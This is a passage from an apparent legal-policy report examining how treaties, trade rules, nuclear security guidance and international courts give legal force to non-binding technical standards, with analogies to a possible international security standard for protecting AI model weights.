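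This answers the objection fairly well, since a society that drops below the goals to win business risks losing its approval. The answer is still partial, because the auditors review only the written rules, so the societies and flag states must make sure that shipyards follow them. The regulation also excludes container ships and passenger ships. Responsibility for protecting model weights could be divided in the same way, with governments deciding what kind of thief a developer must be able to stop and a specialist body working out how.

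### The trade rule that relies on standards

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, distinguishes between standards, which are voluntary, and technical regulations, which are mandatory. Under Article 2.4, a state that needs a technical regulation must use any relevant international standard "as a basis for" it. The duty also applies to standards that are nearly complete.

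The article makes an exception where the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective of the state, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems.

The leading case is a WTO dispute over which fish can be sold as sardines. The European Communities, as the EU was then called in WTO disputes, allowed traders to sell preserved fish under that name only if it belonged to the species *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru exported a different species, *Sardinops sagax*. A voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of two UN agencies, allowed sellers to call that species and 19 others sardines if they added a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained that the European Communities had ignored this standard in their regulation.

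In *EC–Sardines* (2002), the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the WTO's dispute panels, rejected the Europeans' argument that a standard counts only if the standards body adopted it by consensus. The general definition of a standard, in a guide from two large standards organisations, does require consensus, but the drafters of the trade agreement at issue left the word out of their definition and added a note that the agreement covers documents "not based on consensus". A state can therefore lose a vote in a standards body and still have to base its regulations on the result. The Appellate Body stressed that its ruling was only about the trade agreement, and that standards bodies could still require consensus for their own purposes.

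The next dispute was over the words "as a basis for". The Europeans thought a "rational relationship" between the standard and the regulation was enough. The Appellate Body wanted a "very strong and very close relationship" but declined to define it fully. It held that, at a minimum, a regulation cannot contradict the standard it is supposed to be based on.

A state also cannot choose which parts of a standard to use. The Europeans relied on a paragraph that reserved the plain name "sardines" for their own species, and argued that the paragraph on other species was irrelevant to a regulation about *Sardina pilchardus*. The Appellate Body compared this to saying that a minimum driving age of 16 does not relate to anyone under 16. It found the regulation and the standard "manifestly contradictory" because the regulation banned names the standard allowed.

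"As a basis for" probably falls between "conform to" and "taking into account" on the scale of verbs in the law of the sea. In an earlier case on hormones in beef, the Appellate Body held that "based on" does not mean the same as "conform to". It did not decide in *EC–Sardines* whether "as a basis for" means exactly the same as "based on".

The Europeans won on one point, the burden of proof. The dispute panel had told them to prove that the standard was ineffective or inappropriate for their objectives, which included protecting consumers. The Appellate Body reversed this and put the burden on the complaining state. Peru still won, because the panel had not found that consumers in most European countries always understood "sardines" to mean only the European species.

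### Which bodies count?

Codex was an easy case because nobody disputed that it was an international standards body. The question of what counts as one arose ten years later in *US–Tuna II*, a dispute over the American "dolphin-safe" label for tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its label on the rules of a regional dolphin conservation agreement.

The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument in *United States* (2012). An international standardising body has to be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, but new parties could join the dolphin agreement only by invitation, and each invitation required a consensus of the existing parties.

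*Tuna* (2012), a commentary on a trade law blog, found the Appellate Body's decision generous in some ways and strict in others. A standard-setting body need not be a formal organisation, and it may qualify even if it has produced only one standard and mainly does other things. But it must be "recognized", which has both a factual and a normative side. The Appellate Body also considered whether the body followed principles adopted by the WTO committee on technical barriers: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the concerns of developing countries.

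These principles restore some of the role for consensus that *EC–Sardines* had left out. An individual standard still does not have to be adopted by consensus, but a body with no procedure for seeking it now looks less likely to qualify.

An AI security standard could have trouble meeting this test. The home states of the leading developers might want to write one among themselves, since they have the expertise and the secrets. If other states could join only by invitation, the result would not be an international standard under Article 2.4. The standard that the research institute in the earlier example published on its own would have the same problem.

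Open membership does not ensure that poorer states take part. A ministry with two engineers cannot send one of them to committee meetings for several years, so the states and companies that can afford to attend will do most of the drafting. Article 12 of the trade agreement partly addresses this by recognising that developing countries should not be expected to use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. This protects them from unsuitable standards but does not help them influence the drafting.

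On the other hand, Peru, a developing country, used an international standard to win a dispute against a much larger market. Without the standard, it would have had to argue that Europe's naming rule was discriminatory or unnecessarily restrictive, which might have been harder. Poorer exporters can benefit from standards they had little part in writing, as long as those standards restrain richer importers.

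### A limit on regulation

Article 2.4 applies only when a state chooses to regulate. Peru could not have complained if Europe had had no rule on the naming of sardines. The article is therefore closer to the upper limit on coastal states' shipping laws than to the minimum for flag states.

An international standard might require tamper-resistant modules for servers that store model weights to withstand ten hours of attack. A state with no rule on modules breaches no duty. If it copies the ten-hour requirement to protect national security, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade presumes that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another state may try to rebut this. A five-hour rule might contradict the standard, but exporters whose modules last ten hours would have little reason to object. A 20-hour rule is riskier because it would keep out modules that meet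 the standard. The state would have to rely on the exception for standards that are ineffective or inappropriate.

The agreement also covers only products and their related processes and production methods. A module is a product, but a law governing which employees may enter a server room is probably not a technical regulation. Much of a security standard for model weights may therefore fall outside Article 2.4, whoever wrote it.

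National security weakens the rule further. The agreement lists it as a legitimate objective, as the Appellate Body noted in *EC–Sardines*. A government could argue that ten hours is too short to stop a foreign intelligence service, and the complaining state would have to prove that the standard was good enough, which is hard when the evidence about attackers is classified. The complainant can ask for an explanation of the regulation, but the agreement does not require a state to reveal information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

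Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, contains a broader exception that allows a state to take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers claims under the agreement on technical barriers, which has no general security exception of its own. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether such an emergency existed, so a state cannot rely on the exception merely by declaring one. Still, a home state that wanted stricter security rules for AI than the international standard would have several defences.

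### Law behind a paywall

Many standards bodies pay for their work by selling their standards. This matters little while a standard is voluntary, but once a law relies on it, people may have to buy it to find out what the law requires. The EU has the most developed case law on this problem. EU court rulings bind EU institutions and member states' courts, not bodies such as the IMO, but their reasoning could apply to any treaty that incorporates a private standard.

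The EU relies heavily on harmonised standards, which private European bodies draft at the request of the European Commission. Companies do not have to follow them, but products that meet them are presumed to comply with the relevant EU law. In 2018 two campaigning organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four of these standards, which were referenced under EU laws on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because the standards body CEN held the copyright, according to *Is it really all about the money*, a case note by Kanevskaia.

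The Court of Justice of the EU annulled the refusal on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC, which covers electrical products, replied in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the judgment had left their copyright intact. That is correct, but the copyright is worth less when anyone can get the text from the Commission for free. Fortuna reported in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) that the ruling could slow a lucrative business.

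In December 2024 ISO and IEC, the two organisations behind many of the world's industrial standards, sued the European Commission over access to standards. According to the notice of *Case T-631/24* in the Official Journal of the EU (2025), they argue that the Commission failed to consult them, did not separately assess whether the public interest required the disclosure of international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones, and ignored the possible harm to international relations.

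A case about cigarettes has since made that distinction harder to defend. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes emit and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that these methods don't account for smokers partly covering the filter. It also pointed out that the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal.

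On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) that access to the standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". But because the foundation had already seen the official text, it could not use the lack of publication to demand a different method. The Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), adds that the EU must bear the cost of providing free access, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the standards.

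That last point answers the standards bodies' best argument, that somebody has to pay for the drafting. If a legislature wants to use a private text as law, it can buy the right to publish it. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) again stressed that the Court had left copyright untouched. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, reports that at a hearing in March a Commission official had already summarised the case law as requiring standards to be "public, free, and accessible".

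In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would create repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law, cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, and allow wider use of specifications from outside the official standards bodies under certain conditions. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to approve it. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that led to the revision.

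The proposal would also require standards bodies to give small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities an effective role. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small firms' associations welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation. The consumer organisation ANEC argues that standards should follow political decisions rather than replace them, and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for whether they comply with EU law. It also warns against gaining speed at the expense of inclusiveness, which is a real risk if a committee has two years less to hear from people who cannot attend every meeting.

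This problem has already arisen with AI standards. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, led to questions about the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

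### Conditions a treaty can set

A treaty does not have to accept a private body as it is. Before relying on a standard for model weights, the parties could require the body to meet these conditions:

- Open membership: experts from every party can join without an invitation, as in the WTO test. The parties could pay the travel and staff costs of poorer states, since a right to attend is worth little to a government that cannot afford to use it.
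- A published text: anyone can read the official version free of charge, and the parties share the cost of the licence. Publication need not expose a developer's defences. Anyone can read the ISPS Code, for example, but shipowners must protect their own security plans from unauthorised access.
- A revision procedure: the body announces changes in advance and reviews the standard at fixed intervals. The old edition could remain the legal one until auditors appointed by governments have checked the new one against the treaty's goals.
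- Public review: outsiders can comment on drafts. The WTO's code of good practice for standards bodies normally gives them at least 60 days.

The EU's current law, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), contains similar conditions for computing specifications from outside the official standards bodies. Before public buyers may refer to such a specification in the same way as an official standard, the Commission checks that it was drafted openly and transparently and that somebody maintains it. The text must be available on reasonable terms, which can include a fee, whereas the Court now requires free access to standards that have legal effects.

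The same regulation lets a member state or the European Parliament object to a harmonised standard that does not meet the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission can then withdraw the standard's official reference, and products that follow the standard are no longer presumed to comply with the law. A treaty on AI security could give its parties a similar power. If the standards body closed its membership or weakened a requirement, the parties could keep using the last edition they had accepted until they found a replacement.

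## How did guidance on guarding nuclear material become an obligation?

Guidance on protecting nuclear material is the closest precedent for a security standard on model weights, because both are meant to prevent theft rather than accidents. Governments wrote the nuclear guidance as advice. Exporting countries later made following it a condition of sale, and a treaty made its general principles, but not its details, legally binding.

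### What the guidance recommends

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for peaceful nuclear energy, published the guidance in 1975 as an information circular, still known by its document number, INFCIRC/225. It covers physical protection, meaning the guards, barriers, alarms and access rules that prevent theft and sabotage. The current edition, Revision 5, appeared in January 2011. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) led the five-year effort to produce it, according to NNSA's *IAEA Information Circular 225 Revision 5* (2012).

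INFCIRC/225 sorts material into three categories, mainly by how useful it would be to someone building a bomb. For uranium, this depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. The main thresholds for material that has not been in a reactor are below. The uranium weights count only the uranium-235, not the whole mass of uranium:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
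|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | – | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

Ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains 9 kg of uranium-235 and is therefore in Category I, while the same weight enriched to 15 per cent contains 1.5 kg and is in Category III. Category III material should be kept in an area with limited access, and Category I material in an inner area inside a second protected area. The operator should keep the inner area under constant surveillance whenever anyone is in it, for example with a two-person rule, under which nobody works there alone. This rule guards against insiders, and an AI developer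 could apply a similar rule to engineers who can access the model weights.

INFCIRC/225 leaves much of the detail to the state, such as the number of guards or the thickness of walls. The government should assess who might attack and with what skills and weapons, and operators of the most sensitive sites should design their defences against that threat.

The guidance uses "should" throughout. In a paper written before Revision 5, the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade described the guidance as not legally binding in itself. The IAEA cannot order a government to follow it. In the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025*, the Director General wrote that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State".

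### A condition of sale

The Australian paper added that some bilateral agreements make INFCIRC/225 binding by naming it as the standard for nuclear material supplied under them. The buyer's duty comes from the agreement, and the guidance defines what that duty requires.

The United States applies this condition to its nuclear exports through cooperation agreements, which must include a guarantee of adequate physical security. These agreements typically require protection comparable to a named revision of INFCIRC/225 and to any later revision that both governments accept. A new revision therefore does not change the buyer's duty until the buyer accepts it.

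An American company also needs a licence to export reactor fuel. One of the criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) is that "adequate physical security measures will be maintained" for the exported material. To count as adequate, protection in the buyer's country must be "at least comparable" to the recommendations in Revision 5, under a separate rule reproduced in eCFR's *Physical security standards*. This wording resembles the "same effect" test for flag states in UNCLOS, since the buyer can use different measures if they protect the material equally well.

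The licensing rule binds the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American exporters. It does not bind foreign governments, but a country with weaker protection may not get the fuel. The Commission makes one decision for each importing country as a whole and keeps it under review, so poor security at one site could put supplies to other sites at risk.

This is a static reference, and the United States was slow to update it. An older version of the rule, in Chan Robles' *Physical security standards*, names Revision 4, from June 1999. The rule's amendment history implies that the United States switched to Revision 5 only in July 2014. For three and a half years, American export licensing relied on an outdated edition even though American officials had led the work on its replacement. This could happen again, because the IAEA has begun revising the guidance and held two consultancy meetings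 on it in April and May 2025.

A supplier that sets strict conditions may lose sales to one that doesn't. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments coordinate their export policies, reduces this risk by leaving buyers with fewer suppliers that offer looser conditions. Its guidelines tell members to agree on levels of protection with each buyer and describe INFCIRC/225 as a useful basis for the buyer's system. The guidelines are not a treaty, so a member that ignores them breaks a political commitment rather than a legal duty.

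The IAEA's statute allows it to require health and safety measures in projects it assists, such as helping a member obtain a research reactor or fuel. The statute does not list protection against theft among those measures, so the duty to guard nuclear material has come from the individual supply agreements. These have typically required protection comparable to what INFCIRC/225 recommends.

Supply conditions apply only to states that import nuclear material. A country that mines and enriches its own uranium can avoid them, and one that imports only some of its material has promised the supplier nothing about the rest.

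### A treaty of principles

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in March 1980 and entered into force in February 1987, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. It originally required states to protect nuclear material used for peaceful purposes only during international transport. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)* lists 163 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, as parties.

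The 1980 treaty puts the technical detail for transport in its annexes, which contain a table of categories much like the one in INFCIRC/225. If Category I material is stored during a journey, for instance, guards must watch it and be in close contact with a response force. The IAEA has revised INFCIRC/225 four times since then, but the transport levels in the annex have stayed the same.

Article 4 of the convention also prohibits a party from exporting nuclear material unless it has received assurances that the material will have the protection set out in the annex throughout its international journey. Because the article makes no exception for buyers outside the convention, a state that never joined has to accept the treaty's transport standard if it wants to buy from a state that did.

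By the late 1990s, the obvious gap in the convention was material that never crossed a border. On 8 July 2005, governments adopted an amendment that extended the convention to domestic use, storage and transport. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* reports that the amendment requires each party to have an "appropriate physical protection regime" for the nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction.

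The Amendment sets out 12 fundamental principles, which parties must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". One is a graded approach, in which the strength of protection depends on the threat, the kind of material and the possible consequences of theft or sabotage. Another is the use of several layers of defence. The principles contain no thresholds in kilograms and do not mention a two-person rule.

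INFCIRC/225 remains outside the treaty. The Amendment's preamble notes that international recommendations on physical protection exist, change from time to time, and can provide guidance on effective protection. A preamble does not create duties, so this reference is even weaker than the UNCLOS clauses that require states to take standards "into account".

The guidance probably still influences what the convention requires. Revision 5 follows the convention's 12 principles and explains how to put them into practice. If a party let one employee work alone with ten kilograms of plutonium, another party could cite Revision 5 as evidence that this was not "appropriate". The first state could reply that it had other safeguards against insiders, or that a second employee was not practicable. The convention allows disputes to go to arbitration or the ICJ, but a state can opt out of that procedure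 when it joins.

Even with such flexible wording, the Amendment took nearly 11 years to enter into force. It required explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the convention's parties. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security agreement to enter into force* reports that Nicaragua's acceptance met the threshold in 2016, when the convention had 152 parties. That means 102 had accepted the Amendment and 50 had not. The United States ratified it only in July 2015, after years of pressing other governments at nuclear security summits to ratify it.

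States that ratified early were not bound until enough others had ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* shows that Austria ratified in September 2006 but was not bound until 8 May 2016, while Angola ratified in September 2020 and was bound a month later.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 138 parties to the Amendment. That leaves about 26 of the convention's parties with no duty under the treaty to maintain a protection regime for nuclear material that stays within their borders. Only Liberia and Mongolia ratified the Amendment in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA.

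### A duty on every state, with no standard

The UN Security Council had already created a duty for all states, including those outside the convention, when it adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The resolution aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It requires states to develop and maintain "appropriate effective" physical protection for related materials.

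The resolution binds states that had no vote on it, because all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Sohn saw this kind of advance consent in UNCLOS, but the consent in the Charter is much broader. Several governments complained in 2004 that the Council was acting as a world legislature.

Resolution 1540 does not mention INFCIRC/225 or any other protection standard. One likely reason is that its requirement for physical protection also covers chemical and biological materials, for which no comparable guidance existed. Naming a detailed text would also have strengthened the complaint that the Security Council was legislating.

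The Council asked states to report on their measures within six months. Two years later, 129 of the UN's 191 members had reported, according to the committee that oversees the resolution. The figure was 185 of 193 in the committee's 2022 review. Many of the states that reported had no nuclear material to guard.

The reports show much less about the quality of protection. The committee uses a matrix to record which laws and enforcement measures each state has, but says the matrix is not a tool for measuring compliance. A state with a modern guard force and one with an old statute and a padlock may both get an entry under physical protection. Without an agreed standard, the committee has no basis for telling the second state that its protection is inadequate.

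Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, argued in 2008 that the words "appropriate effective" already set a meaningful minimum, because protection is effective only if it can defeat the kinds of attack that terrorists and criminals have shown they can carry out. This reading is sensible and would hold states to results rather than paperwork. But the Council has not adopted it, and a committee that works from written reports could not easily apply it. The reporting record suggests that a universal duty with no standard can get governments to pass laws and answer letters, but that someone else has to judge whether the protection works.

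### Checking security without revealing it

As in aviation security, that judgement is difficult because the details have to stay secret. Parties must send the IAEA the laws that put the convention into effect, but they do not have to hand over information that would endanger their own security or the protection of the material, such as guards' schedules.

The main outside check is voluntary. A government can request a mission from the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which the IAEA set up in 1995. The service had carried out 100 missions in 60 states by 2023, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*. IPPAS completed five more in the year to June 2025. At least 103 of the convention's 163 state parties had therefore not hosted a mission by 2023, though many of them have little or no material to protect.

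Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security* describes a typical mission. Experts from eight countries and one IAEA official, led by an official from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, visited a nuclear power station and a fuel plant. They met the regulator, the police, the intelligence service and other authorities, and reviewed computer security and transport as well as guards and fences.

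According to the public account, the team praised Romania's efforts, made recommendations and found good practices for other countries to copy. The account gives no details of the recommendations. The host government receives the full report in confidence and decides what to do about it. A mission produces no score, unlike ICAO's aviation audits.

Confidentiality probably encourages governments to invite these teams and be frank with them. Romania has hosted four missions, the first in 1997. But a government that fears embarrassment or has something to hide need not invite one. And because the reports are confidential, other states cannot use them to decide whether a neighbour is meeting its duties under the Amendment.

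Suppliers have more power to check. The American licensing rule accepts written assurances from the buyer's government, but the regulator also considers information from visits and exchanges with that government. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that American teams had made 55 such visits between 1994 and 2010 and found that protection met the IAEA's guidelines in only about half of them. The office also found that the teams had not systematically returned to sites that fell short.

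That result counts against relying on assurances alone, since the governments had promised adequate protection. The American teams could conclude that a site fell short because they had a detailed standard, INFCIRC/225, to compare it with, whereas the Resolution 1540 committee has only the words "appropriate effective".

Parties to the Amendment also hold conferences to review how well the convention is working. The first took place in 2022, and the IAEA is preparing the second for April 2027 in Vienna. At these conferences, the parties can discuss the convention's text and its implementation in general, but they do not inspect sites.

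### Why governments accepted the duties

Dependence on suppliers seems to explain the most specific duties. A country that wants a reactor and can't build one has little choice but to accept the seller's terms. It also needs fresh fuel every year or two, so the seller can keep asking about security long after the reactor opens. Countries that supply advanced AI chips might be able to set similar terms if developers couldn't easily buy the chips elsewhere.

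This pressure is weakest on the states with the most dangerous material. The nuclear powers make their own material, and the convention exempts material held for military purposes, which includes most of the world's highly enriched uranium. The exemption made it easier for those states to join. A treaty on model weights that exempted military systems might similarly attract the leading AI powers, but it would not cover some of the most valuable targets.

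Even states that protected their own nuclear material well had reason to worry about theft elsewhere, since a bomb made from one country's plutonium could go off in another. Reports of trafficking keep attention on the problem but are a poor measure of the danger. In 2025, 34 of the 145 states in the IAEA's incident database reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. The IAEA attributes the increase to late reporting of older cases. Many incidents involve radioactive devices that thieves can sell for scrap, or contaminated metal at recycling plants, rather than material useful for a bomb.

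Governments adopted the Amendment less than four years after the attacks of September 2001 but then took more than a decade to bring it into force, so fear alone was not enough to make them act quickly. The shipping security code took effect much faster, helped by tacit acceptance.

Broad wording made the treaty duties easier to accept. A government could ratify the Amendment without changing its guard force if it believed its existing regime was "appropriate", and ratifying required very little of the many parties with no bomb-usable material. Most of the detailed duties came from bargains in which the buyer got something in return. If the Amendment had required every party to follow INFCIRC/225 and its later revisions, states would have known much better what they owed one another, but fewer would probably have joined.

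## When do courts hold states to best practices that no treaty makes binding?

Another state may use an outside standard against a state in court even if that state has joined no treaty that names the standard and depends on no supplier. Many international duties are loosely worded, like the duty to keep an "appropriate" protection regime for nuclear material, and a court that applies one needs something to compare the state's conduct with. Judges have worked out how to use non-binding standards mainly in disputes about rivers, whales and the seabed. They have been more cautious in practice than some of their general statements suggest. No court in the cases below found a state in breach solely because it had not followed a non-binding standard.

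### Dams on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube for electricity, flood control and navigation. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing risks to its environment and to Budapest's water supply. Czechoslovakia then began operating an alternative scheme on its own territory, which affected Hungary's access to the water.

Articles 15 and 19 of the 1977 treaty required both states to maintain the river's water quality and protect nature, but set no technical limits. In paragraph 140 of its 1997 judgment, the ICJ held that "current standards must be taken into consideration" when evaluating environmental risks. It reasoned that the two articles imposed a continuing duty, whose content therefore had to evolve. The holding applied even to a project the parties had designed 20 years earlier.

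The Court referred only to new norms and standards in a large number of instruments from the previous two decades, without saying which standards it meant. McGarry (2022) argues that the judgment's terminology did not speed up the clarification of environmental law and may have slowed it.

The standards affected what the parties had to do next, but they did not decide who had broken the treaty. According to the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), a press release on the judgment, Hungary had no right to abandon its part of the works and Czechoslovakia had no right to operate its alternative. The parties now had to "look afresh" at the power plant's environmental effects and negotiate a satisfactory flow of water into the old riverbed. They could incorporate new norms into the project by agreement, so either party could still reject a particular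 standard. Slovakia, which had taken over the treaty, asked the Court for a further judgment in 1998 and dropped the request only in 2017.

### A pulp mill on the River Uruguay

Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising two pulp mills on the river that forms their border. Only one, built at Fray Bentos by the Finnish company Botnia, went into operation there. Article 41 of the two countries' 1975 river treaty required each state to prevent pollution through rules and measures "in accordance with" applicable international agreements and, where relevant, "in keeping" with the guidelines of international technical bodies.

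In 2010, the ICJ gave different weight to the agreements and the guidelines mentioned in Article 41 of the river treaty. A state's rules had to comply with the agreements, which were already binding. The state also had to take the guidelines into account so that its rules were compatible with them. The Court rejected Argentina's broader argument that Article 41 made whole environmental treaties part of that treaty.

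The Court used a 2001 European Commission reference document on the best available techniques for making pulp and paper to decide whether Uruguay had taken enough care over the mill's technology. Neither state had a duty to follow the document, but both treated it as the industry standard. It showed that the mill's basic chemical process already accounted for about 80 per cent of world pulp production. The Court also looked at the waste water discharged per tonne of pulp and found no evidence that the mill fell short of the best available techniques.

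In the *Pulp Mills* case, the outside standard helped Uruguay, the state accused of pollution, but the judges also examined monitoring data from the river. They found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to co-operate over the plans but not its substantive duties to protect the environment, according to the International Court of Justice's press release *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010).

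The Court used non-binding guidelines from the UN Environment Programme in the same way. They say that an environmental assessment should describe practical alternatives "as appropriate". Argentina complained that Uruguay had not assessed other sites, but the Court was not persuaded, noting that Botnia had evaluated four locations.

### Mining the deep seabed

Under UNCLOS, a company that wants to explore for minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction needs a state to sponsor it. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS advised on how much care a sponsoring state must take.

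The International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, had adopted rules for two types of mineral deposit, nodules in 2000 and sulphides in 2010. Only the 2010 rules required "best environmental practices". The Chamber observed that scientific knowledge had advanced and that the Authority's member states had become convinced that such practices were needed. It concluded that the practices could be seen as part of every sponsoring state's duty of due diligence, and that the older rules should be read in that light unless there was a specific reason not to.

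The Chamber also explained that the duty changes because measures that are diligent enough at one time may become inadequate as knowledge improves, and because riskier activities call for more care. It added that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and the ICJ later adopted this passage.

This is a strong use of best practice, but the circumstances favoured it. The requirement came from an intergovernmental body with power to regulate seabed mining, and the body's members had already accepted the requirement for sulphides. The opinion gives less support to a standard from an industry association. The opinion was also advisory, so the Chamber did not have to decide whether any state had fallen short.

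### Whaling in the Antarctic

The 1946 whaling convention lets its parties issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". A Japanese programme that started in 2005 aimed to take about 850 minke whales a year, along with some fin and humpback whales. Australia sued Japan at the ICJ, and New Zealand intervened. Both states relied on resolutions and guidelines of the International Whaling Commission to argue that the research exception let scientists kill whales only if no other method would work.

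In March 2014, the International Court of Justice held that Australia and New Zealand had overstated the legal significance of the International Whaling Commission's resolutions and guidelines. Many of the resolutions had passed without Japan's support, so they did not show that the parties had agreed on what the whaling convention meant. The texts that had passed by consensus only asked governments to consider whether non-lethal research methods were practicable.

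Japan still lost, by 12 votes to 4. The parties had a duty to co-operate with the Commission, and the Court said they should therefore give "due regard" to its recommendations that they assess non-lethal alternatives. Japan showed little evidence that it had studied these alternatives. The Court also found that Japan had not justified the number of whales it planned to kill, and that the programme had produced few scientific results. For these reasons together, it concluded that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research.

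The consensus recommendations counted against Japan because it had hardly considered them, but the resolutions it had opposed did not bind it to a new reading of the convention.

### Hydroelectric plants on the Indus rivers

A 1960 treaty requires India to let the western rivers of the Indus system flow to Pakistan, but allows it to build hydroelectric plants on them within design limits. Silt builds up behind the plants' dams. One way to remove it is to open gates low in the dam, draw the reservoir down and let the river wash the silt out. But low gates would also let India release or hold back most of the stored water, and Pakistan negotiated the treaty's limits partly to prevent this.

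In 2007 a neutral expert, an engineer with power to settle technical differences under the Indus Waters Treaty, concluded that India could draw a reservoir down below what the treaty calls the dead storage level. But in February 2013 arbitrators in a case about India's Kishenganga plant held that the treaty banned this except in an unforeseen emergency, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025). The arbitrators considered the best design to be the best one achievable "within the constraints imposed by the Treaty". They looked at engineering practice mainly to check that their reading was workable, and found that India had other ways to control silt.

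The Kishenganga arbitrators gave more weight to customary environmental law, which is binding. In December 2013 they required India to keep at least 9 cubic metres of water per second flowing below the dam. But they refused to use custom to cancel rights that the treaty expressly gave.

A second arbitral panel, set up for a later case between the two states, interpreted the design limits more fully on 8 August 2025. India took no part in the case. It had announced in April that it was holding the treaty in abeyance, but the panel said this announcement did not affect the panel's powers. The panel told designers to start with the treaty's limits and consider engineering best practice only within them. For instance, the treaty allows a low outlet only where it is "necessary". India had argued that deep gates were "state-of-art" because the same gate could clear silt and let floods through.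 The panel thought this argument, by itself, would not show that such a gate was necessary.

Outside engineering practice still helped to answer several questions:

- **Whose practice counts?** The treaty refers to "sound and economical design". The panel held that this means practice that states generally follow, notably the publications of the International Commission on Large Dams, a professional body, and not the habits of India or Pakistan alone.
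- **What is a spillway?** The treaty does not define the term. The panel consulted engineering literature from the period, including a 1950 handbook, and concluded that in 1960 the word meant an opening at the top of a dam. A modern "orifice spillway" deep in the dam therefore counts as an outlet and falls under the stricter rule.
- **How much water may a plant store to meet changes in demand for power?** Pakistan wanted a formula based only on the river's flow. The panel held by four votes to one that the calculation must also include the plant's capacity and expected load, largely because engineers understood the treaty's terms that way.
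- **How high may the dam wall rise above the full water level?** The treaty gives no figure. The panel held that India may add only the height it needs for safety, and that international standards determine this height unless the two states agree otherwise.

The last of these rulings comes closest to making an outside standard binding, because a wall higher than international safety standards justify would breach the treaty. But the panel did not apply its rulings to any particular dam, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025). The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026) has since announced a supplemental award on water storage, dated 15 May 2026.

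### The 2025 climate opinion

The ICJ explained most fully how non-binding standards affect a state's duties in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025. It confirmed that customary law requires every state to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate, and that this is a duty of due diligence. The full text, in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), lists seven elements that help to determine what diligence requires:

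- appropriate measures, including laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover both public and private operators
- scientific and technological information, which states must actively seek
- relevant international rules and standards
- the state's capabilities
- precaution where the science is uncertain
- assessment of risks and environmental impacts
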